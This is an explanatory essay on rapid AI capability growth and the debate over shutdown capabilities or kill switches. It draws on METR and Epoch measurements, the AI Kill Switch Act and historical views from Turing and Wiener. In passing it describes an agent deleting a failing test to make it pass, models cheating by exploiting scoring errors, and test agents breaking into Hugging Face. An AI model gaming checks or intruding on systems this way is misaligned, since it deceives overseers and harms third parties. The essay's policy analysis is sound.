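# Rapid AI progress as a risk to society, and the case for a shutdown capability

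## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved so quickly in the 2020s that some researchers, company heads and lawmakers now regard the speed of progress as a danger to society. Many of them conclude that developers or governments need a dependable way to stop an AI system that is doing serious harm. Newspapers and bills call this a kill switch. Critics doubt that progress is as fast as it looks or that such a switch could work, and some think the power to use it would be more dangerous than the systems it is meant to stop.

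The case for a kill switch runs through five steps.

1. The capabilities of AI systems, meaning what the systems can do when they try, improve markedly every few months.
2. Safeguards, testing and law take longer than that to develop.
3. The gap raises the chance of severe harm, including loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people find it hard or impossible to regain it.
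4. People could stop some such events early if they had the means ready.
5. So developers should build and test those means, and perhaps the law should require them to.

Steps 1 to 3 describe a problem, and steps 4 and 5 describe a remedy. The "so" in step 5 also depends on the unstated assumption that the harm the means prevent outweighs their expense, disruption and misuse. Someone could accept the rest of the argument and still reject this assumption.

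### Terms

A *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules written by a programmer, as in older software. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 were frontier models in the summer of 2026, and will stop being frontier models once newer ones are clearly more capable. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's *weights*, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A company can stop the model on its own servers by turning them off, but this does not stop copies running on other people's machines.

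An *agent* is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. A chatbot asked about trains to Madrid describes the options, while an agent compares fares on booking sites, fills in the form and pays. In the news article *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compared the model to an actor and the software around it, which engineers call the harness, to the stage and the script. This matters for shutdown because the model, like an actor, can be replaced. If one company cuts off its model, the same harness may connect to a competitor's and continue the task.

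*Misalignment* means that a system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. For example, a programmer might tell an agent to make a failing software test pass, and the agent might delete the test, which follows the instruction but defeats its purpose. The term does not imply malice or consciousness. Journalists more often write that an agent has "gone rogue", which an Associated Press explainer carried by Boston 25 News defined as taking action beyond its assigned task.

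*Release cadence* is how often new models come out. A company that ships a slightly improved model every six weeks may be making slower progress than one that ships a far better model once a year. Step 1 of the argument is about how much models improve, so frequent releases are weak evidence for it.

*Shutdown capability* is the tested ability to slow, suspend or stop an AI system quickly. Testing is part of the definition because a procedure that nobody has rehearsed may fail when it is needed. The popular name is "kill switch", but people use it loosely, sometimes for any guardrail that might keep an agent from unwanted action. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) starts from industrial safety: at a refinery, an emergency system halts the process when it detects hazardous conditions. An AI equivalent need not be all or nothing. Under the bill described in Congressman Ted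 Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers of AI systems would have to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". A company might, for example, cut an agent's internet access while the underlying model goes on answering ordinary questions. A *shutdown order*, by contrast, is the decision by a developer, official or court that a system must slow down or stop.

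### What "societal-scale" adds to ordinary product risk

Much of product safety depends on learning from harms that are small and happen one at a time. A faulty kettle hurts the household that bought it. The maker can then recall the model, the victims can sue, and engineers can design next year's kettles with the failure in mind. This approach fails for a societal-scale harm, which strikes many people at once and spreads across institutions that depend on one another. Such a harm may also be impossible to undo, so what people learn from it comes too late to help.

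Technical outages in November 2026 give some idea of how broad such disruption could be, though not how severe. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, described disruptions to email, air travel and banking. The Trump administration insisted that the incidents were unrelated, and the director of national intelligence said that investigators had ruled out a cyberattack. The outages are therefore not evidence about AI, but they do illustrate how many separate services an ordinary person relies on in a day.

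The phrase varies most in the severity of the harm it covers. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, issued a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and more than 350 researchers and executives signed it. The bill that Lieu introduced in 2026 would let officials intervene after ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from unintended AI conduct, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Those harms are far smaller than extinction, and someone who thinks extinction far-fetched can still want a way to stop a system that is corrupting hospital records in forty cities. Boston 25 News reported no consensus on how likely a catastrophe is and no widely accepted estimate of when one might happen.

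Much of the argument rests on the risk of irreversible harm. An operator can usually restart a model that was paused by mistake, but waiting too long to pause it may cause a permanent loss. This favours stopping early only as long as a shutdown causes little disruption. As more organisations build AI into their work, shutdowns become more disruptive, and one can itself affect society as a whole. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt business workflows overnight.

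### Turing on the power supply, Wiener on knowing when

The idea of switching off a thinking machine is almost as old as the electronic computer. On 15 May 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk on BBC radio, "Can Digital Computers Think?", as part of a series by five British computing pioneers. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reconstructs the history of the series from transcripts, because no recording survives. The BBC repeated Turing's talk on 3 July. The series aired on the Third Programme, the BBC's highbrow service, where a broadcast drew an estimated 90,000 listeners in 1949. That figure seems not to have grown much by 1951.

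Turing mentioned the power supply only in passing. He said that if machines came to think better than people do, the human species ought to feel greatly humbled, even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". His subject was human pride, and he assumed for the sake of argument that the switch would work. The broadcast therefore gives little support either to a kill switch or to doubts about one. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought that, if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. In another talk from about the same time, he said he expected machines to take control at some stage. Historians still disagree about how much he was joking.

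A less famous passage of the broadcast is closer to the modern worry. Douglas Hartree, who opened the series, had assured listeners that a computer carries out its instructions literally and blindly. Turing agreed that a machine does only what people order it to do, but added that the people giving the orders may not understand what they are asking for or foresee the results.

Turing left open how people would know when to cut the power. Nine years later, Norbert Wiener took up that problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, knew of checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He argued that a machine can escape people's control without being more intelligent than they are. If it works faster than they can understand what it is doing, their criticism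 comes after the task is over. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before the car stops.

He then argued that people act by feedback: they do something, see the result and correct themselves. Even a working off switch is therefore useless to an operator who lacks the information to decide whether to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient has sound muscles but cannot sense where his legs are, and so cannot stand. With a fast enough machine, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". His most everyday example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, though nothing in the example suggests that he was unable to stop it.

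Wiener argued that people might be able to stop a machine at any moment and still not know in time that they should. This point is subtler, and more useful to anyone designing a shutdown, than the warning Boston 25 News credits to him, that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines. Where people cannot intervene in time, he advised them to be quite sure beforehand that the purpose put into the machine is the one they really want, which today would count as work on alignment.

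Wiener wrote about how fast a single machine operates. The 2026 argument is also about how quickly each generation of machines overtakes the last. Both kinds of speed leave people less time to react, but neither depends on the other. For example, an agent could carry out a harmful sequence of actions in minutes even if no better agent appeared for another decade.

### How the premises come apart

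Even if capabilities outrun safeguards and severe harm grows more likely as a result, it does not follow that anyone could stop the harm early. The system might finish acting before its operators noticed anything, as Wiener feared, or a copy of its weights might be running on computers that nobody can find. Some harms might also build up through thousands of firms' ordinary use of AI, with no single moment at which a stop would make sense. If all severe harms were of these sorts, the fourth premise would be false even though the first three were true, and the argument would not support its conclusion.

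They are probably not all of these sorts. In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, said that a stop confined to one building or data centre could be "trivially easy", a matter of pulling a plug or blocking the internet connection. According to the article, a global stop might mean shutting down the internet. Step 4 is only the claim that people could stop *some* events, and Vermeer's local case makes that considerably more plausible. It is much harder to say how many of the dangerous events would stay local.

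Requiring a shutdown capability may be wrong even where a shutdown would work. The Indian Express (2026) reported fears that hackers could seize a built-in switch and that an abrupt stop could disrupt power grids and financial systems. It also claimed that most experts consider kill switches impractical, but cited no survey, so the reasons deserve more attention than that claim. Frazier (2026) raised a separate legal objection in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, calling it dangerously unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

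The case for a shutdown capability can hold even if there is considerable doubt about how fast AI is improving. Refineries have emergency shutdown systems, and the case for those doesn't depend on rapid improvement in refining technology. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of a severe AI accident is 2% a year, a shutdown would stop one such accident in four, and each accident would cost $100 billion. The capability then saves an expected 0.02 × 0.25 × $100 billion, or $500 million a year, which can be compared with the costs of building it, testing it and occasionally misusing it. If alarm about rapid progress has made the risk estimate twice the true figure, the saving falls to $250 million, which may still be well above those costs. If a shutdown would stop no accidents, the saving is zero however fast AI improves.

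According to the argument, fast progress raises the chance of an accident. It may also lower the share of accidents that a shutdown can stop, because each new system might get around controls that engineers designed for the last one. If the claim about speed is true, a shutdown capability could therefore be both more necessary and less reliable. If the claim is exaggerated, that mainly weakens the call for haste and the case for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance.

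Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has objected that AI systems do not yet seize computers and resist being turned off, and that many participants in the debate know little about the technology. Giella reports that Gates would prefer mandatory monitoring. Yet if people can still turn these systems off, the fourth premise is well supported for now, and monitoring would supply the information that Wiener thought an operator needed. Gates's objection weakens the case for legally requiring companies to keep their systems stoppable only if they would do so anyway.

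### Why legislatures took it up in 2026

The question reached Congress in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reported that their announcement also cited Anthropic models whose advanced cyber skills had led the Commerce Department to restrict access to them. It listed ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI among the safety groups behind the bill. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of several rival companies agreed, though this did not commit them to a kill switch. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said that society might eventually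 want rules on one. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who had vetoed a kill-switch mandate about two years earlier, told a panel of experts to study the idea. President Trump dismissed talk of an AI takeover as a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor David Sacks opposed Amodei's plan, and the British government rejected calls for a kill switch, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate shutdown bill. The November elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress. Late that month the Kill Switch Act was still in committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the new members arrived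 in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

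## How fast AI capabilities are improving

The argument starts from the claim that AI systems improve markedly every few months. It is easy to verify that companies release new models that often, but harder to measure how much better each one is, because capability has no natural unit. Most of the public evidence comes from two measurements: an index that combines many tests into a single score, and the *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

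### Frequent releases and the size of each gain

Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from nearly 40 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. No single benchmark can measure progress for long, because early models fail almost all of it and later ones pass almost all of it. Epoch AI therefore uses all the scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Researchers can then compare two models that were tested on entirely different benchmarks, provided that enough other models were tested on both sets. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

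Epoch AI's table of record-setting models shows uneven gains that do not track the time between releases. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024 with a score of 136.6, and its o1 added 6 points 96 days later. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro added 2 points after another 104 days, and 16 days after that, OpenAI's o3 added 2.4. All four scores have 90% confidence intervals wider than 2.4 points, so the last two gains are hard to distinguish from noise.

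The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature improved by only 6 points a year. In a longer series, Epoch AI found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though it warned that the estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. A typical year's gain is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

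The speed-up may be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI looked for it in separate measures, and the three that showed it were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which suits reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct results. Tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that degrees Celsius do. A rise on the index from 130 to 140 may therefore be a larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 140 to 150. If so, nobody can strictly say that progress has "doubled in speed", though they can still say that the newer model is better. The time horizon partly addresses this objection because it is measured in hours, a unit everyone understands.

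### How METR obtains a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, which has five steps.

1. Researchers assemble self-contained tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.
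2. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages their successful times. Where nobody has a usable time, a researcher or outside expert estimates one.
3. The model attempts each task six to eight times, working as an agent.
4. For each model, METR plots success against task length and fits an S-shaped curve, which starts high for short tasks and falls as they get longer.
5. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

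In a technical note on this method, METR (2026) gives the equation of the curve, which simplifies to *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which *p* is one half) and β is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), so it is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and a sixteenth when β is 0.5.

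For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, *h* is about 12 hours and β is roughly 0.6, so its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. The same curve predicts that the model would complete a 48-hour task about 30% of the time, but METR's suite can't test this because it has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people. People often misread it as the time a model can work alone, but agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The human times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelance contractor would be. An engineer who already knows the code might need much less time.

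### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR (2026) published revised estimates, called Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It had increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table below combines those estimates with METR's later ones. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
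| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes (32 to 106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours (1.2 to 3.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours (2 to 8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | early 2026 | beyond the 16-hour limit of reliable measurement |

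When METR added the last entry in May 2026, it noted that its suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) had already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated in its February progress report. The series therefore shows very large gains up to early 2026 but provides little evidence about the pace since then.

The figures up to Opus 4.5 predate a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026. Its fitting procedure had included a term that penalised steep curves. A flatter curve lengthens the 50% horizon of a strong model and tends to shorten that of a weak one, so the penalty exaggerated the progress from weak models to strong ones. Removing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If horizons double every 89 days, a 20% cut equals about one month of progress.

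### Why the doubling times disagree

The *doubling time* is how long the horizon takes to double. METR's original paper estimated it at about seven months for the period from 2019, and the January update reproduced that result, at 196 days. METR also calculated it for newer models, and found 131 days (a little over four months) for those released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

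Much of the difference comes from the starting date. Two versions of GPT-4 from March and November 2023 have nearly identical time horizons (3.5 and 3.6 minutes). A trend that starts in 2024 leaves out that flat period, so it looks steeper. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributed the four-month figure to METR's original plot, but the original paper reported a doubling time of about seven months overall and only a possible acceleration since 2024.

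The choice of tasks also affects the result. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the old suite and 89 days with the new one. The new suite lowered the time-horizon estimates for the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which widened the gap between old and new models. METR considers the new suite better, but it gave no confidence interval for the 89-day figure, which is based on few models.

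The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, separately tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, but it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster one. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that the February estimate used an 80% success rate and limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (chunks of text). A model that needs more tokens to finish a long attack counts as failing, so the tests may understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

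A quantity that doubles every *d* days grows by a factor of 2^(365/*d*) in a year, so small differences in doubling time produce large differences in annual growth.

| Series | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| AISI cyber tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
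| AISI cyber tasks, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

If a model has a one-hour time horizon, its successor a year later would have a horizon of about 3.6 to 17 hours, depending on which METR trend continued. A company planning its safety tests would have to allow for a model that can do tasks that take a person anywhere from a long afternoon to two full working days.

The ECI fits the middle of this range. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. A rise of 14 points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. The rule comes from comparing the same models on both scales, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it does show how the same progress can look linear on one chart and exponential on another.

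### How much the measurement errors matter

Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have measured human completion times, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. METR found in a technical note that estimates typically fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. The longest estimates are probably too high on average, which inflates the time horizons of the best models.

An analyst's choices can greatly change a model's estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the tasks it has made public, to 7 hours 38 minutes if it corrects for noise in the task lengths, and to 5 hours 20 minutes if it does both. The model's mistakes on very easy tasks also raise the estimate, because they make the fitted curve shallower. If METR counts every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed, the horizon drops from 12 hours to 9.

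Yet even the difference between 12 hours and 5 hours 20 minutes is only slightly more than one doubling, so it would move the date at which models reached a given horizon by three and a half to eight months, depending on the trend. If the same percentage error affects every model, the doubling time doesn't change. In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation.

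That defence fails if the errors grow with the length of the task. For example, METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data. In a list of the method's limitations published by METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors passed on a colleague's related warning that if METR has consistently misjudged the long tasks, it may have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

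In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) identified a different distortion. He fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this easier range between May 2024, when GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour, so some of the speed in the 89-day figure is probably an artefact. But progress did not slow much afterwards. Going from an hour to 12 hours took another year, a doubling roughly every 100 days, or every four months using the lower figure from private tasks.

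### Success rates, cheating and test software

A success rate of 50% is too low for many uses. METR notes in its list of limitations that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or higher. It cannot measure a 99% horizon because that would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon, at around 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview according to Naam. METR responds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher reliability to follow the same trend. That supports the trend, but the shorter horizon is more relevant to users who need reliable results today.

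At its 50% horizon, a model may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate may be more than enough for an attacker who can try many targets and ignore the failures.

Scores also depend on what counts as success. Models sometimes cheat, such as by exploiting an error in the scoring program, and METR flags suspicious runs for people to review and rescore. Near the limit of the suite, a few of these decisions can change the score a lot. As an invented example, suppose a model passes 6 of 10 attempts at a 16-hour task, two of them by cheating, and its fitted curve passes through the resulting success rate with a steepness of 0.6. The horizon is about 31 hours if METR counts the cheating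 as success, 16 hours if it discards those two runs, and about 8 hours if it counts them as failures.

The harness around the model also affects its measured time horizon. When METR moved from its own software, Vivaria, to the widely used Inspect, it ran the same tasks on both. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Both changes are within the confidence intervals, but they are large enough to reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

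### Benchmarks and real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the chart, which is based on software tests, to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that interpretation. Its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score, and the AI agents it tested did substantially worse when researchers judged the overall quality of their work.

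Time horizons differ greatly between kinds of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends from very different starting points. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

Naam's stronger objection rests on data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. He calculated that their models reach 80% success on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark trends would predict tasks 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. If the 33-fold gap stayed fixed, real work would trail the benchmark by about five doublings, or a little under two years at one doubling every 131 days. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is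 growing, because the task length at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

If he is right, the benchmarks overstate both how capable the models are and how fast they are improving. But his claim covers only a few months at one company, and the 16-minute figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. A company's own researchers may also work up to ten times faster in their field than the people METR timed, which would explain part of the gap. His evidence is a good reason to doubt forecasts of AI doing year-long projects by 2027, but a weaker reason to doubt that the models are improving quickly.

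METR has tried to close the gap with harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) evaluated public models on longer and more open-ended work. Newsroom America reported that some capabilities continued to grow exponentially but that models were weaker on tasks that required judgment. When asked to design new tests for AI systems, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

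### Signs of a faster pace in 2026

The newest evidence of acceleration concerns a single company. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November 2026 that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed the acceleration mostly to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's version of the ECI, models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

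METR called the estimate very uncertain and gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists the main caveats: the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and unusually slow growth from 2023 to 2025 may make the recent pace look more impressive. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

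The finding also depends heavily on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepted that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but argued that the unreleased models rule this out. If he is right, public benchmarks lag behind the systems that companies already use internally, and a regulator who relies on those benchmarks would see the acceleration late.

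### The version of the premise that survives

The claim that AI gets "better every few months" is well supported for tasks with clear goals and automatic checks, especially in software, mathematics and cybersecurity. In METR's series, the length of task that the best models can complete has grown at least threefold a year since 2019, and probably about sevenfold a year since 2023. The evidence is weaker for the 17-fold figure and for any claim that the pace doubled in 2026. The evidence doesn't show that AI becomes twice as useful, or twice as reliable in ordinary work, every few months.

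The evidence of rapid AI improvement is strongest for tasks with a clear goal and immediate feedback. This limit is less reassuring than it may seem, because such tasks include some of the skills that people most want to contain. Someone breaking into a computer system, for example, has a clear goal and finds out at once whether the attack worked.

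## Why rapid improvement could endanger society

The worry about rapid AI progress is mostly that it leaves society less time to prepare. A model that can break into a hospital's network is a threat however long it took to build, but if it takes ten years instead of one, the hospital has nine more years to fix the faults that weaker models expose. This worry applies even if current models are fairly harmless, as long as later ones might not be.

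### The arithmetic of arriving late

Suppose a measure of capability doubles every *d* months, and a safeguard takes *L* months to go from design to everyday use. If engineers design the safeguard for the best systems of the day, the best systems will be 2^(*L*/*d*) times higher on that measure by the time it is in use. For a safeguard that takes 18 months, the factor is about 23 if capability doubles every four months, which is close to METR's trend since 2023, and about 6 if it doubles every seven months, which is close to METR's trend since 2019.

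| Time to build the safeguard | Factor if capability doubles every 4 months | Factor if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 18 months | 23 | 6 |
| 36 months | 512 | 35 |

A one-month delay in building a safeguard matters little at either rate of AI progress, but a three-year delay matters a great deal. Halving AI's doubling time squares the factor by which AI improves during the delay, and halving the time it takes to build the safeguard cancels that increase. Building safeguards faster can therefore do as much good as slowing AI down.

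If *L* and *d* both stay the same, so does the factor, and safeguards are always late by the same multiple, which is bad but stable. For safeguards to fall further and further behind, as people often say they are, either progress must accelerate or safeguards must take longer to build. This is why so much of the debate is about whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

The formula also assumes that engineers design safeguards for today's systems and that a safeguard loses value as systems improve. Engineers can instead design for the systems they expect in 18 months, and the value of some safeguards hardly depends on how capable the system is. A hospital with paper copies of its drug charts can keep treating patients after an attack by even a very capable system.

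### Why a longer time horizon is not proportionally more danger

A 23-fold increase over 18 months in the length of tasks a model can complete would not make it 23 times as dangerous. Harm also depends on many other things, such as what the model can access and what its users want. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same 18 months would add about 21 points, roughly the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. That is a large gain, but few people would say GPT-5 is 23 times as dangerous as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

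Danger probably rises in steps. Suppose breaking into a particular bank takes a skilled person 30 hours. A model whose time horizon doubles from 5 hours to 10 is still unlikely to manage it, so the bank's risk barely rises, but a later doubling from 20 hours to 40 makes success more likely than not. A chart of time horizons can't show where such thresholds lie.

Real attacks are also messier than test tasks. According to a review of METR's original paper on the blog emptysqua.re, METR used 16 factors to rate how messy a task is, such as whether mistakes are irreversible and whether success is hard to recognize. These factors hinder AI systems more than people.

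### Tests that finish after the next model

Developers and outside evaluators test models to find out which safeguards each one needs, so slow testing delays those safeguards. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, models now take only months to master tests that designers expected to stay hard for years. Evaluators then have to build new tests before they can assess the newest models.

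Outside reviews take time even when a company cooperates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, and METR published it 16 weeks later, on 5 November. By then Anthropic had finished training two newer models, according to the dates in The Indian Express. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but this finding does not automatically apply to the newer ones.

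Companies usually test their models before release, but a model can do harm before it is released, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Faster progress increases this risk because it gives companies more reason to use a strong new model internally before they finish testing it.

### Defenders who need time to patch

A software flaw stops being useful to attackers only after someone has found it, the maker has written a patch and users have installed it. AI can speed up finding the flaw and writing the patch, but installing the patch often depends on people and schedules. A hospital cannot restart a scanner with a patient inside, and a factory may wait for its yearly maintenance. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see where the flaw was.

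Suppose 10,000 organisations run a faulty program and 95% of them install the patch within a month, leaving 500 exposed. If attackers need two months to turn a patch into a working attack, most of those 500 may install it in time. If a new AI model lets attackers do it in an afternoon, even organisations that patch within a week are at risk, although they are no slower than before.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cited Claude Mythos Preview as proof that frontier models pose real risks to the financial sector and critical infrastructure. His company makes the model, so he is not a neutral source. AISI's measurements of cyber tasks support his view of the direction of the trend, but they don't show how much damage would follow.

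### Laws that take years

Lawyers call the gap between technology and law the *pacing problem*, a term popularised by the legal scholar Gary Marchant. It is easily confused with "pacing" AI, which means limiting how fast AI advances and is one proposed answer to the problem. Legislatures are slow partly by design, because debate, committee hearings and court review are meant to prevent hasty use of state power.

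An American example gives some idea of the delay. According to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026), Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar proposed a bill in November 2023 that would have let developers of critical AI systems certify themselves against technical standards. A committee advanced a version in 2024, and in July 2026 the two senators were preparing a new bill. Between the two bills, the longest time horizon METR measured rose from a few minutes to more than 16 hours. Some of the delay arose because many members of Congress did not want to regulate AI, rather than from slow procedure.

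Passing a law sooner also has a drawback. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is called *Collingridge's dilemma*. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads, describes a related *evidence dilemma* for AI. Officials who act on limited evidence may impose ineffective or unnecessary rules, while those who wait for strong evidence may leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in capability.

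Speed makes both dilemmas harder, because a technology becomes entrenched sooner and evidence about one generation of models goes out of date when the next appears. Anthropic's record on legislation is an example. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected severe risks but did not know what form they would take, so it feared that an early law would miss the important ones. Anthropic supported laws in California and New York that require developers to disclose their safety procedures. Amodei now wants binding tests and a government power to block dangerous models, and he worries that policymakers' early steps are at least a year behind the technology.

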